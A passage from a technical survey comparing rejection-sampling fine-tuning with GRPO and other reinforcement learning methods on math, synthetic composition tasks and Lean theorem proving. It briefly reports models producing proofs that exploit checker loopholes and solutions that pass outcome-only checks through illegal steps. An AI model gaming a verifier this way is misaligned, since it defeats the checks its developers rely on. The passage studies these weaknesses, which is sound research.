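RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models without using any failed solutions. Plain RAFT, which has the same training step as RFT, was 4.0 and 2.5 points behind GRPO.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that GRPO is essentially a form of filtered fine-tuning. GRPO gives every token in a solution the same credit, and with right-or-wrong rewards, all correct solutions to a problem get one score and all incorrect ones another. The update therefore raises the probability of correct solutions and lowers that of incorrect ones, with weights that depend on how often the model solves the problem. Samineni and colleagues replaced these weights with equal ones and got results close to GRPO's.

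That version also trains on failures, so it is not RFT. They also tested a version that trains only on successes, again with fresh samples at every step. The table compares the methods on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle where the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target.

| Model and test | Successes only | Successes and failures | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 51.7% | 55.7% | 55.9% |
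| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 75.0% | 76.4% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, GSM8K | 82.0% | 83.5% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 44.0% | 37.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 53.6% | 65.9% | 71.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, Countdown | 56.9% | 54.9% | 56.0% |

Training on successes alone scored roughly three to four points below GRPO on GSM8K. On Countdown, it scored 18 points below GRPO for one model and slightly above it for the other two. The evidence that filtered fine-tuning matches GRPO is therefore strong only for the version that also uses failures.

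In an earlier comparison, RFT needed only a few rounds of sampling to do at least as well as reinforcement learning. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) compared iterated RFT with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 models on the human-written GSM8K solutions. In each round of RFT, they sampled 96 solutions per problem and retrained the original model on the distinct correct ones.

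Two rounds of RFT raised greedy accuracy on GSM8K from 41% to 48% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 48% to 53% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The best PPO runs reached 46% and 51%. When both methods started without human solutions, PPO was one point ahead on GSM8K, but on SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, the smaller model scored 58% with RFT and 44% with PPO. RFT used about ten times as many samples as PPO when both started from the fine-tuned models, but each took about a day to train.

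These results suggest that RFT doesn't always need fresh samples at every step. The number of training problems may matter more. Havrilla and colleagues had more than 7,000 problems and Xiong and colleagues about 860,000, while Chaudhry's RFT models trained four or eight times on solutions to at most 100 problems. Repeating so few problems makes it easy for a model to memorize particular solutions. None of these experiments varied the number of problems and the sampling frequency separately, so we can't tell from them how much each contributes. PPO may also have been a weaker baseline than GRPO.

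Low starting scores may also make the methods look more alike. In Samineni and colleagues' tests, DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, a model already tuned for mathematics, scored 0.07% on GSM8K before GRPO and 82.4% after it. Most of that rise must come from giving answers in a form the verifier accepts. Xiong and colleagues' starting score of 41.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 is also far below the score Chen and colleagues reported. If every method gets the same large gain from formatting, RFT will seem to match most of GRPO's improvement even when it improves the model's mathematics less.

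The choice of measure does not explain the disagreement. Xiong and colleagues report sampled accuracy and Chaudhry's main results use greedy decoding, but Chaudhry's gap is wider in sampled accuracy, at 17 to 25 points, than in greedy decoding.

Havrilla and colleagues also measured coverage. Within 96 attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 72% of GSM8K test problems after fine-tuning on human solutions and 80% after RFT. Some of that difference arose because coverage fell during fine-tuning on the human solutions. A model fine-tuned on them for half as long solved 76%. They conclude that RFT and PPO found little that a model lightly fine-tuned on human solutions would not have found in the same number of attempts.

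Coverage rose much more when training started without human solutions, from 27% to 83% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The starting figure is suspect, however, because with two worked examples in the prompt, this model had a greedy accuracy of only 3%, lower than the smaller model's 5%. The prompt may have hidden much of what the larger model could do, and RFT may then have taught it to answer in the expected way.

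### Failed samples

RFT discards failed solutions, which seems to matter more as training goes on. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Over the same period, the entropy of the RAFT++ model, a measure of how varied its next-token choices are, fell much faster than that of the GRPO model. A model that writes nearly the same solution every time rarely finds a better one. When Xiong and colleagues raised the limit on how much token probabilities could increase, entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ performed better late in training.

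Training on failed samples as well as correct ones does not always improve results. With Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm that gave +1 for success and −1 for failure reached 24.2%, less than plain RAFT's 25.9%. It improved most when Xiong and colleagues removed problems on which all four samples failed. They credit much of GRPO's success to ignoring these problems, which RFT also does. However, subtracting the average reward for each problem also removes the training signal when every sample fails, and in their tests this change alone did not improve training. Ignoring such problems therefore can't be the only reason GRPO works.

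In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that learned only from correct solutions and another that learned only from incorrect ones. Both were trained on the MATH training problems, with eight solutions to each problem sampled from the current model. The version that learned from correct solutions resembles RAFT more than single-round RFT, because its samples always come from the current model.

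| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with successes at one-tenth weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training on successes raised pass@1 but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. On MATH, the base model was already ahead at four attempts, and its lead grew to 5.7 points at 256. Training only on failures raised pass@1 on MATH even more, without reducing pass@256. The AIME differences are less reliable because the test has few problems.

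Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by looking at single tokens. Suppose the model's next token could be "7" with probability 50%, "2" with probability 30% or "6" with probability 20%, and that both "7" and "2" lead to correct solutions. If the model samples "7" and succeeds, training raises the score of "7" and lowers the other two in proportion to their probabilities, so "2" falls more than "6" even though "2" would also have worked. If the model samples "6" and fails, training lowers the score of "6" and raises those of both correct tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Ordinary next-token training on correct solutions, as in RFT, moves the scores in the same directions as success-only reinforcement learning.

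This describes individual samples. Averaged over all possible samples, the two kinds of training have the same objective, because raising the total probability of correct solutions lowers the total probability of incorrect ones by the same amount. The difference in results must therefore come from the limited number of samples and the details of the optimizer.

Limited samples can have this effect even on a problem that the model always solves. Training on failures changes nothing there, because the model produces none. Training on successes keeps reinforcing whichever correct solutions the model happens to sample, so a correct solution can disappear by chance, as in the earlier example with solutions A and B.

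Zhu and colleagues found an even larger difference with Qwen3-4B, a model that can answer either directly or after long "thinking". They trained it in direct mode. Training on failures raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scored in thinking mode, and GRPO did about as well. Training on successes brought no improvement and lowered pass@k considerably on MATH. It reinforced the solutions the model wrote most often in direct mode, but did not bring out the ability the model already had in thinking mode.

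Training only on failures does not always work. When Samineni and colleagues trained their two Qwen2.5 models this way, both scored 0% on Countdown. Both had scored below 0.1% before training, whereas Zhu and colleagues' models were much stronger at the start. Making a wrong solution less likely helps only if much of the probability moves to correct ones, and little of it is likely to in a model that almost never succeeds.

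Training on failures can also make solutions longer. Samineni and colleagues point out that the usual form of GRPO divides a solution's penalty by its length, so a long wrong solution is penalized less per token than a short one. On Countdown, wrong solutions grew much longer under both GRPO and their version trained on successes and failures, but not when training used only successes. GRPO also lengthened solutions in Chaudhry's experiment, but the division by length doesn't explain that result because the implementation left it out.

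### A comparison on causal reasoning

Comparisons of reinforcement learning with "supervised fine-tuning" do not always test RFT, even when they seem to. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters to calculate probabilities in networks of ten linked variables. Each question concerned the effect of observing a variable, the effect of setting it to a value, or what would have happened had it been different.

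On the first two kinds of question, RLVR beat supervised fine-tuning for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models when training and test questions were of the same kind. It did worse for the smallest model, and on the what-if questions at every size. But the supervised models learned to answer directly, while the RLVR models reasoned first. Reasoning alone has a large effect, since on the first two kinds of question the 32-billion-parameter model did better when prompted to reason, without further training, than after supervised fine-tuning. The result is therefore weak evidence about how RLVR compares with RFT, which trains on written reasoning.

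The experiment is more informative about what a model needs before training starts. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model tried to work through the calculation but rarely succeeded. RLVR made it skip the calculation more often, and in one set of 80 outputs, the share with no step-by-step summing of probabilities rose from 36% to 80%. RFT could go wrong in the same way, because if a model's reasoning almost always fails, many of the solutions that pass an answer check will be lucky guesses.

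## Synthetic tasks that the starting model almost never solves

Mathematics benchmarks are poor tests of whether a model has gained new abilities. Outsiders rarely know what a pretrained model has read, and with enough attempts it may solve nearly every problem before training starts, as Chaudhry's base model did even on invented number puzzles. Other researchers have built tasks that the starting model almost never solves. They choose what the model learns first, then add steps to the problems until it fails. If the answers are long, the model can't succeed by guessing either. But we may learn little about competition mathematics from tasks like rewriting strings or adding 100-digit numbers.

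### Combining string functions

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares iterated RFT with RLVR on a task of this kind. Yuan and Chen's group is not the one that named RFT in 2023. The task uses 25 string-transforming functions with meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighboring letters and func_15 puts brackets around each letter, so applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives «a»«b».

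Llama 3.1 8B Instruct first learned each function separately. Yuan and colleagues showed it a function's code, sampled ten solutions to each of 50,000 problems, and kept the correct ones. They then deleted the code from the prompts and trained the model on the solutions, so it had to memorize what each function name meant. This stage is itself a form of RFT, and it made unsolvable problems solvable, since a model that has never seen the code can't tell what func_16 does. But the prompt supplied the missing information, much as STaR's hints supplied answers, so the result doesn't show that a model can discover such information by sampling.

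The main comparison used two separate sets of functions. The model was trained on pairs of functions from one set and tested on combinations from the other, with the code hidden throughout.

| Method, trained on pairs | New pairs | New triples |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated RFT | 15% | 2.6% at most |
| RLVR | 64% | 27% |

The model needed RLVR training on pairs of functions to learn to combine them. When RLVR used only single functions, accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found, on data-structure problems, that RLVR on separate skills did not teach a model to combine them.

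On triples, the RFT model made the same kind of mistakes as the starting model. More than half of its solutions ignored the combination, for instance by working through only one function, and over a third misread how the functions fitted together. The model trained with RLVR on pairs never ignored the combination, and its most common mistake was getting a single function wrong. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified the mistakes.

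Yuan and colleagues also drew pass@k curves for a model trained with RLVR on single functions and pairs. The starting model caught up on those tasks as the number of attempts grew, as it does on many mathematics benchmarks. On chains of five functions, however, the trained model's lead widened from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. Random guessing is very unlikely to produce the right string, so this is good evidence that RLVR raised the chance of solving some problems from below about one in 1,000 per attempt to above it. For RFT, they reported only average accuracy over 16 samples, not pass@k.

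### Whether the method or the recipe failed

A shortage of samples probably doesn't explain RFT's poor result. Each round used about 500,000 samples if it followed the settings of the first stage, whereas the whole RLVR run used roughly 150,000. But RLVR sampled from an updated model about 600 times, and RFT only about six. Xiong and colleagues found that filtered training with frequent fresh samples came close to GRPO, so six large rounds may be a weak version of RFT.

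The filter may also have kept solutions that reached the right answer by a faulty method. Some functions leave many strings unchanged. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbors, which does nothing to "abc", so a solution that ignores func_16 and only adds the brackets is still correct. Training on such solutions would encourage the mistake that the RFT model kept making. RLVR rewards them too, but it also penalizes the same shortcut on every problem where it fails. Yuan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

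Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, give indirect support for it. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short programs that transform grids of numbers. Adding 100 two-step examples that no single operation could explain raised pass@64 on new two-step problems from zero to about 18%. When a single operation could explain the examples, pass@64 stayed at or below 1%. The examples came from a program generator, so this is evidence about supervised training in general.

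In a later study, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) gave RFT a fairer test. They trained a small transformer from scratch on an invented rewriting game whose rules replace groups of letters with single letters. For example, the rules nd → q, iq → s and qs → a shrink "ndiq" to "qiq", then "qs", then "a". During pretraining, the model saw only random chains of single steps, some shrinking the word and some expanding it. It then had to reduce long words to a given letter.

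The tasks are difficult because each solution is limited to 256 tokens. On the harder problems, writing out every step would exceed that limit, so the model has to combine steps, such as going straight from "ndiq" to "qs". Within 1,024 attempts, the pretrained model solved ten of the 16 problems at the easiest level, three at the next, one at the third and none at the two hardest.

GRPO and RFT used the same problems, batch size and optimizer. RFT improved faster at first and then levelled off. GRPO kept improving, and its lead over RFT was largest at the hardest levels, where it solved problems within 16 attempts. Both methods drew four samples per problem from the current model, so infrequent sampling can't explain this gap.

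Because every rule is known, Abdulsalam and colleagues could check each step the models wrote. The RFT model tried many shortcuts, but most broke the rules. The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so a solution with an illegal step could pass, and RFT would then train on that step along with the rest.

GRPO can push against such steps because it compares successes and failures on the same problem. If n of G samples succeed, and a particular kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures, GRPO makes that step more or less likely according to the sign of

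$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

Suppose two of four samples succeed, and an illegal step appears in one success and both failures. The step's frequency among successes minus its frequency among failures is 1/2 − 1, which is negative, so GRPO makes the step less likely. RFT trains only on the successes and copies the step from one of them. As in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the difference arises because training uses limited samples.

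The experiment shows a weakness of RFT when the filter checks only the outcome. A filter that rejected illegal steps would remove this particular fault, but it might leave too few solutions to train on.

"Unsolvable" here means unsolvable within a token limit. With more tokens, the pretrained model might solve some of the hard problems by writing out every step, so the limit makes this a test of finding shorter methods. This is clearer in a follow-up experiment, where Abdulsalam and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits one step at a time. The model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within a limit of 128 tokens, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 within 16 attempts at four increasing levels of difficulty.

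The model learned more than memorized strings. It correctly applied one shortcut on seven of the nine circuits where that shortcut was available, even though training had never required it. It never used a second, structurally different shortcut that would have helped on 11 circuits. The follow-up tested only GRPO, so it provides no evidence about RFT.

### What the starting model has to know

Models trained with RLVR don't always learn to combine skills. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic in a number system with eleven elements and scrambled names. In some problems the model must find the result of a series of operations, and in others it is given the result and must find the starting number. They first trained the model on worked solutions to both kinds, then used GRPO to train it on chains of three to five such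 problems, in which each answer feeds into the next problem.

GRPO greatly improved performance on the longer chains when the worked solutions included chains of two problems. Without those chains it brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this is in tension with the string experiment.

The two results may differ because reinforcement learning started with problems of different lengths. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, many of which their starting model could already solve with repeated attempts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of at least three parts. A model that can sometimes solve two-step problems gets useful training signal from them, but may get almost none from longer ones.

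Another of their experiments shows that lucky answers can fill that gap without teaching the model anything. A model that had seen only solutions that work forward through the operations solved 10.7% of the harder find-the-starting-number problems before GRPO and 11.0% after, close to the 9% expected from guessing among eleven elements. A model that had seen both forward and backward solutions learned during GRPO which to use, and its accuracy across both kinds of problem rose from 47.0% to 95.7%. On the find-the-starting-number problems, RFT would have trained the forward-only model mostly on lucky guesses.

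In Ma and Anand's task, RFT has no correct solutions to train on. A model trained only on single operations wrote 512 programs for each of 500 two-step problems, and none of the 256,000 programs was correct. With GRPO, it solved no more than 1% of the problems within 64 attempts (pass@64). Once the model had learned from 100 suitable two-step examples, GRPO improved pass@64 by about two points, but the gain disappeared by 512 attempts, and there was no detectable improvement on three-step problems. The three-step result is harder to reconcile with the string experiment, in which training on pairs helped with triples, and success on some two-step problems is evidently not always enough for a model to solve three-step ones.

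Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* that the separate skills matter too. Their questions about invented people required the model to combine memorized facts with facts given in the prompt. When the model had first learned both to recall facts and to read them from the prompt, GRPO gave gains that were still visible at 512 attempts. When the model had instead trained directly on the combined questions, the version without GRPO caught up within about 32 attempts. They compared GRPO with fine-tuning on supplied solutions, so we can't tell from this study how RFT would have done.

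RFT itself can teach a model to combine skills if the starting model is prepared for it. In *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on simple tasks such as finding the next letter of the alphabet, joining letters, and multiplying a letter's character code. For the prepared version, they placed random letters before some of the worked solutions, so the model learned to write a solution after other text. They merged the models for two tasks by combining their parameters. At test time, a tag made the merged model write a second piece of reasoning after the first.

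They then ran a single round of RFT on at most 500 combined problems with known answers but no worked solutions. The table shows accuracy for merged versions of Llama 2 7B.

| Combined tasks | Ordinary start, before RFT | Ordinary start, after RFT | Prepared start, before RFT | Prepared start, after RFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter and multiplication | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 72.0% |
| Joining and next letter | 12.5% | 23.0% | 19.1% | 46.0% |
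| Joining and multiplication | 2.3% | 29.7% | 3.0% | 40.0% |

The last row shows that RFT can bring a large gain even when a single attempt rarely succeeds. But the preparation didn't always help. On joining and next letter, the ordinary merged Qwen2.5-7B model rose from 54.8% to 83.3%, while the prepared one rose from 19.2% to 33.9%.

Given these results, it is hard to argue that RFT cannot teach composition at all. But Yin and colleagues measured accuracy rather than pass@k, and tested on the same combinations they used for RFT, so the rise from 16% to 72% could be sharpening. The rise gives little evidence about problems that the starting model almost never solves.

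### Extending the range one step at a time

The strongest evidence that a model can train itself far beyond its starting range comes from Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*. Most of their models were transformers with 14 million parameters, trained from scratch on a single task. The procedure works as follows:

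1. Train a model on easy problems with correct answers, such as sums of numbers with up to 16 digits.
2. Have it answer slightly harder problems, such as sums with 17 digits.
3. Discard answers that look unreliable, if the task needs a filter.
4. Train the model on the old and new data together, then repeat with problems one step harder.

In the addition experiment, the starting set had two million examples and each round added 50,000. The method closely resembles iterated RFT, but it uses no answer key after the start, which makes the task harder. The table shows the results.

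| Task | Hardest problems with supplied answers | Reached through self-training | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, digits written in reverse | 16 digits | 100 digits | None |
| Copying or reversing a string | 10 characters | Over 120 characters | None |
| Addition, digits in normal order | 10 digits | About 75 digits | Length |
| Multiplication | 5 by 5 digits | 10 by 10 digits | Length and agreement |
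| Shortest path through a maze | 9 moves | 30 moves | Agreement |

Accuracy was nearly perfect at most of these lengths. For addition in normal order, it stayed above 98% up to 70 digits. All answers came from greedy decoding and had to match exactly to count as correct, so lucky guesses among many samples can't account for the results.

Lee and colleagues did not measure pass@k for the starting models, but repeated sampling would almost never produce a correct long sum if the model were even moderately unreliable on the extra digits. If it got each digit beyond the sixteenth right half the time, its chance of getting all 84 extra digits of a 100-digit sum right would be about 5 in 10²⁶.

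The procedure never relies on such luck, because each round requires only a small step of generalization. A model trained on sums of up to 16 digits answers most 17-digit sums correctly, since the rule for adding two digits and carrying is the same at every position. Training on those correct answers makes it reliable at 17 digits and better at 18. By the time it reaches 100-digit sums, it has trained on 99-digit ones.

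The support argument doesn't account for this kind of transfer between problems. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that a curriculum can expand coverage in a similar setting, where every step follows the same fixed rule.

As Lee and colleagues' models went through more rounds, they handled a wider range of lengths beyond their training data, so later rounds could add several lengths at once. This cut the rounds needed for 10-by-10-digit multiplication from 41 to 19. For addition and copying, the researchers chose how many lengths to add by checking accuracy on test problems, which requires correct answers that a developer may not have. Pretrained Llama models with one and three billion parameters progressed faster on reversed addition than the small model, and the larger Llama model did best.

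### How errors stop the process

Wrong answers that pass the filter become training examples, so the next round starts from a worse model. If each round kept 99% of the previous round's accuracy, accuracy would fall to about 55% after 60 rounds. Lee and colleagues call the collapse they observed an error avalanche. Without filtering, it stopped progress on normal-order addition and on mazes.

Filtering made a large difference in multiplication. After seven rounds without a filter, accuracy on 6-by-6-digit problems was only 13.7%. Many wrong answers were too short because the model had skipped intermediate steps, so Lee and colleagues discarded any output more than ten tokens shorter than the longest in its batch. They also trained five models from different random starts and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it. On 5-by-6-digit problems, the models averaged 31% accuracy, but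 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. With both filters, the models became nearly perfect at 6-by-6-digit problems.

Agreement works because separately trained models tend to make different mistakes. It would fail on a mistake they all share, whereas an answer key would catch the mistake whenever the final answer was wrong.

For mazes, Lee and colleagues also tried a program that checks the model's path, which brings the experiment closer to ordinary RFT. Checking that every move was legal worked much better than checking only that the path ended in the right place. The rewriting game had a similar problem, where solutions with illegal steps passed a check of the final letter. Voting among three models did about as well as the program.

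When Lee and colleagues deliberately added errors to the data for reversed addition, the model tolerated some before its accuracy collapsed. Realistic errors, such as a dropped digit or a digit that was off by one, did more damage than random numbers. The model tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after five.

More self-generated data can also reduce accuracy. When models that were less than 98% accurate on 11-digit sums generated more training examples, the resulting models did worse on both 11- and 12-digit sums. They were trained on the same total number of 11-digit examples, but the larger sets contained a greater variety of wrong answers.

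On 19-digit sums where the model had trained on its own wrong answers, its accuracy fell further in later rounds. It could still improve on longer sums if there weren't too many wrong examples, apparently by treating them as exceptions.

The procedure also needs problems that get harder in small, known steps, and a model that can handle the next step. Lee and colleagues note that multiplication without written intermediate steps fails the second requirement, because the model generalizes too poorly to produce useful answers. Competition mathematics has no equivalent of adding one digit, and a problem rated slightly harder may need a completely different idea. Formal theorem proving also lacks problems graded in this way, but a program can check every step of a proof.

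## Repeated training rounds in formal theorem proving

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and a checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The checker rejects solutions in which two mistakes cancel, which would pass a check of the final answer alone. Lucky guesses are also rare, because a proof has no short final answer to guess. Developers tend to reuse the same large pool of statements in every round of training, so they can record the round in which the model first proves each statement.

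The checker still has occasional loopholes. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), a screen for known exploits flagged many proofs that had counted as successes.

A more common problem is that the formal statement differs from the intended theorem. Models translate most of these statements from ordinary language, and *DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 20% of its translations were incorrect even after filtering. If a statement is false, every attempt to prove it is wasted. If its assumptions are contradictory, as in one translation that assumed z² = −1 for every complex number z, a model can prove any conclusion from them. To catch such cases, Xin and colleagues had the model try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone and dropped the statement if it succeeded.

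### What a proof in a later round shows

The training loop is iterated RFT with a proof checker as the verifier, and each new model attempts the statements that remain unproved.

A model that first proves a statement in round five may do so because of the training or only because it has made more attempts. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving each of 1,000 statements on any attempt, and it makes 16 attempts per statement in each round. Without any training, it would prove about 149 statements in the first round and about 78 new ones in the fifth. The total would therefore keep rising even if retraining between rounds had no effect.

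Testing the base model with the same total sampling budget would separate these explanations. If it proves as many statements as the retrained models, the later rounds added only samples. The AI proofs of open problems in 2026 came from whole systems, so they don't show the effect of this training step alone.

### An early comparison with search alone

Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) ran such a control in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*. Their 774-million-parameter model had been trained on the human proofs in mathlib, Lean's main library. It suggested single proof steps, and a search program tried them in Lean and continued from the most promising position. Each search could use up to 4,096 suggested steps.

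Each round consisted of one search per training statement, followed by retraining the original model on all the proofs found so far. The model also learned to estimate how long the rest of a proof would be, partly from positions the search had failed to resolve. The loop therefore made some use of failures, unlike pure RFT.

The number of mathlib training statements proved rose from 17,390 in the first round to 19,476 in the ninth. For comparison, Polu and colleagues ran a second loop that searched without retraining the model. On mathlib statements outside the training set, the loop with retraining accumulated proofs clearly faster. It also beat an estimate of what the fixed model would achieve with all the extra compute spent on retraining. That estimate extends a fitted curve, so it is less certain than the direct comparison.

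They then added 5,600 inequalities that a program built by combining well-known ones, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, at seven levels of difficulty. The model saw worked proofs for only 100 easy examples. With retraining, it proved six of the 800 hardest statements, while the fixed model proved none. Training on proofs of easier statements seems to have helped the model prove harder ones, as with the small transformers that learned to add ever longer numbers.

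Polu and colleagues describe the hardest level as completely out of reach of sampling alone, which is a stronger claim than the data support. Each statement received only about eight searches. If the fixed model had a 1-in-20 chance of proving each of the six statements in a single search, it would still fail to prove any of them about 9% of the time.

The loop also depends on statements of suitable difficulty. Polu and colleagues wrote 327 more by hand, mostly from mathematics competition textbooks, and the model had proved only 100 of them by the end. They judged that the model could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning.

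### Proofs per round in later provers

Writing formal statements by hand is slow, so later developers had models translate existing problems. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) describes 3,363 translated statements. A prover found 782 proofs for them in the first round and 1,011 in the second.

Xin and colleagues expanded the pool to about 712,000 statements. Many were false, so their model tried to prove each statement and its negation in parallel, stopping when either attempt succeeded. They tracked progress on miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 formal statements, many from competitions. Over four further rounds, pass@128 on the test half rose from 34.0% to 39.3%, 41.4%, 45.1% and 46.3%. The last gain was three problems, but the validation score rose by almost five points in the same round, so it is unclear whether progress had stalled.

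Since every model had 128 attempts per test problem, extra sampling on those problems can't explain the rise. Sharpening still could.

In *Goedel-Prover*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 proofs per statement in each round and kept one correct proof for each statement solved. The table shows their progress on Lean Workbook, a public collection of 140,000 translated statements, as they added other statements to the pool.

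| Round | Other statements in the pool | Lean Workbook statements proved so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140,000 | 20,600 |
| 3 | 270,000 | 24,400 |
| 5 | 882,000 | 27,000 |
| 7 | 1,640,000 | 28,800 |
| 9 | 1,640,000 | 30,300 |

The number of new proofs shrinks over time, much as it would for a fixed model that kept sampling. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Xin and colleagues reports results for a fixed model with the same total budget, so we can't tell from these counts how many proofs needed the training. Lin and colleagues took their first proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, an existing prover trained with reinforcement learning, so their first round was distillation and only the later rounds used proofs from their own models.

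Provers differ in how soon the gains shrink. For theorems about optimization, *OptProver* (2026) reports that the first round improved pass@1 and pass@32 the most and that later rounds added less and less. *OProver* (2026) reports improvement in every round, but its prover also looks up earlier proofs and uses Lean's error messages to repair failed attempts. Either feature could account for some of the continued progress.

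Proof length is an unreliable guide to difficulty. *BFS-Prover* (2025) treats a rising average length as a sign that later rounds reach harder theorems. But the average could also rise with a fixed model, which would tend to find short proofs first. In Polu and colleagues' experiment, the average length fell from 4.8 steps to 4.0 while the number of proved statements rose.

### Where the loop stalls

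In *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) spent more than 20,000 CPU-days on Lean Workbook and proved about 13% of its statements. Statements that stayed unproved took 98.5% of the computing time. They raised the search budget from round to round, so their later proofs reflect both training and more sampling.

Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, measured how few new correct proofs a model finds once repeated training stalls. In a run with Isabelle, another proof checker, their model had proved 11.4% of the Lean Workbook statements. It then wrote 2.5 million proof attempts for the rest, and only 131 were correct, about one in 19,000. Retraining on so few proofs had almost no effect.

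The Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) has the model write practice problems for itself. Given a statement it has already proved, the model proposes a related conjecture and then tries to prove it. For example, from the fact that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, it proposed that 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every whole number n of at least 1. The model trains on its correct proofs, as in iterated RFT. It also trains on conjectures it proved, but in at most a quarter of its attempts, so that it learns to propose problems near the limit of its ability. The current model could prove at least 47% of the conjectures, which gave it far more to learn from than the leftover statements did.

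The conjectures could also become too alike. In early experiments, most came to involve algebraic manipulation, even when the model started from a number theory statement. Dong and Ma corrected this by giving more weight to conjectures that resembled the unproved statements.

In an equal-budget control experiment, STP made 32 attempts per unproved statement and 32 per conjecture, with no more conjectures than statements. Ordinary iterated RFT and a fixed model each made 64 attempts per statement. STP proved more statements than either, even though up to half of its attempts were on its own conjectures. More sampling can't explain that advantage, so training on the conjectures must have helped it prove the original statements.

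After 48 rounds, STP had proved 28.5% of the about 89,000 statements left in Lean Workbook once Dong and Ma had removed duplicates. They checked 20 of the unproved statements by hand and found that 13 were unprovable, some because the translation or the original problem lacked an assumption, such as that a variable is positive. If those 20 are typical, only a little over half of the collection is provable. Faulty statements therefore account for part of any plateau in the share proved.

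### Starting provers with thousands of attempts

The table compares starting provers with trained ones on the miniF2F test problems as the number of attempts increases. If training only sharpened the starting provers, they should catch up. An attempt is a whole proof search for Polu and colleagues' model and a single written proof for the others.

| Training | Attempts per problem | Starting prover | Trained prover |
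|---|---|---|---|
| Polu and colleagues | 1 | 25.9% | 29.6% |
| Polu and colleagues | 64 | 33.6% | 36.6% |
| STP | 128 | 50.4% | 57.2% |
| STP | 3,200 | 53.3% | 61.1% |
| Goedel-Prover | 32 | 50.0% | 57.6% |
| Goedel-Prover | 3,200 | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| Goedel-Prover | 25,600 | 58.5% | 64.7% |

The starting provers don't catch up with the trained ones when given more attempts. STP's lead grows from 6.8 to 7.8 points, and Goedel-Prover's is still 6.2 points at 25,600 attempts. In most of Yue and colleagues' RLVR comparisons, by contrast, the base model overtook the trained one within tens or hundreds of attempts.

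The STP rows come from a version that ran the loop only on Lean Workbook, so its lead can't come from practice on miniF2F's validation problems during the loop. The Goedel-Prover comparison is less direct because its "starting prover", DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, supplied the first proofs, but Lin and colleagues trained a related pretrained model.

These comparisons give both provers the same number of attempts on the test problems, but they don't count the samples used in training. In a late round, Lin and colleagues sampled about 28 million proofs, enough for roughly 117,000 attempts at each of the 244 test problems. Dong and Ma list DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL at 60.2% with 102,400 attempts, still below Goedel-Prover's 62.7% with 3,200. But all the rounds together used several times as many samples as one late round, so this comparison still doesn't fully equalize the sampling budgets.

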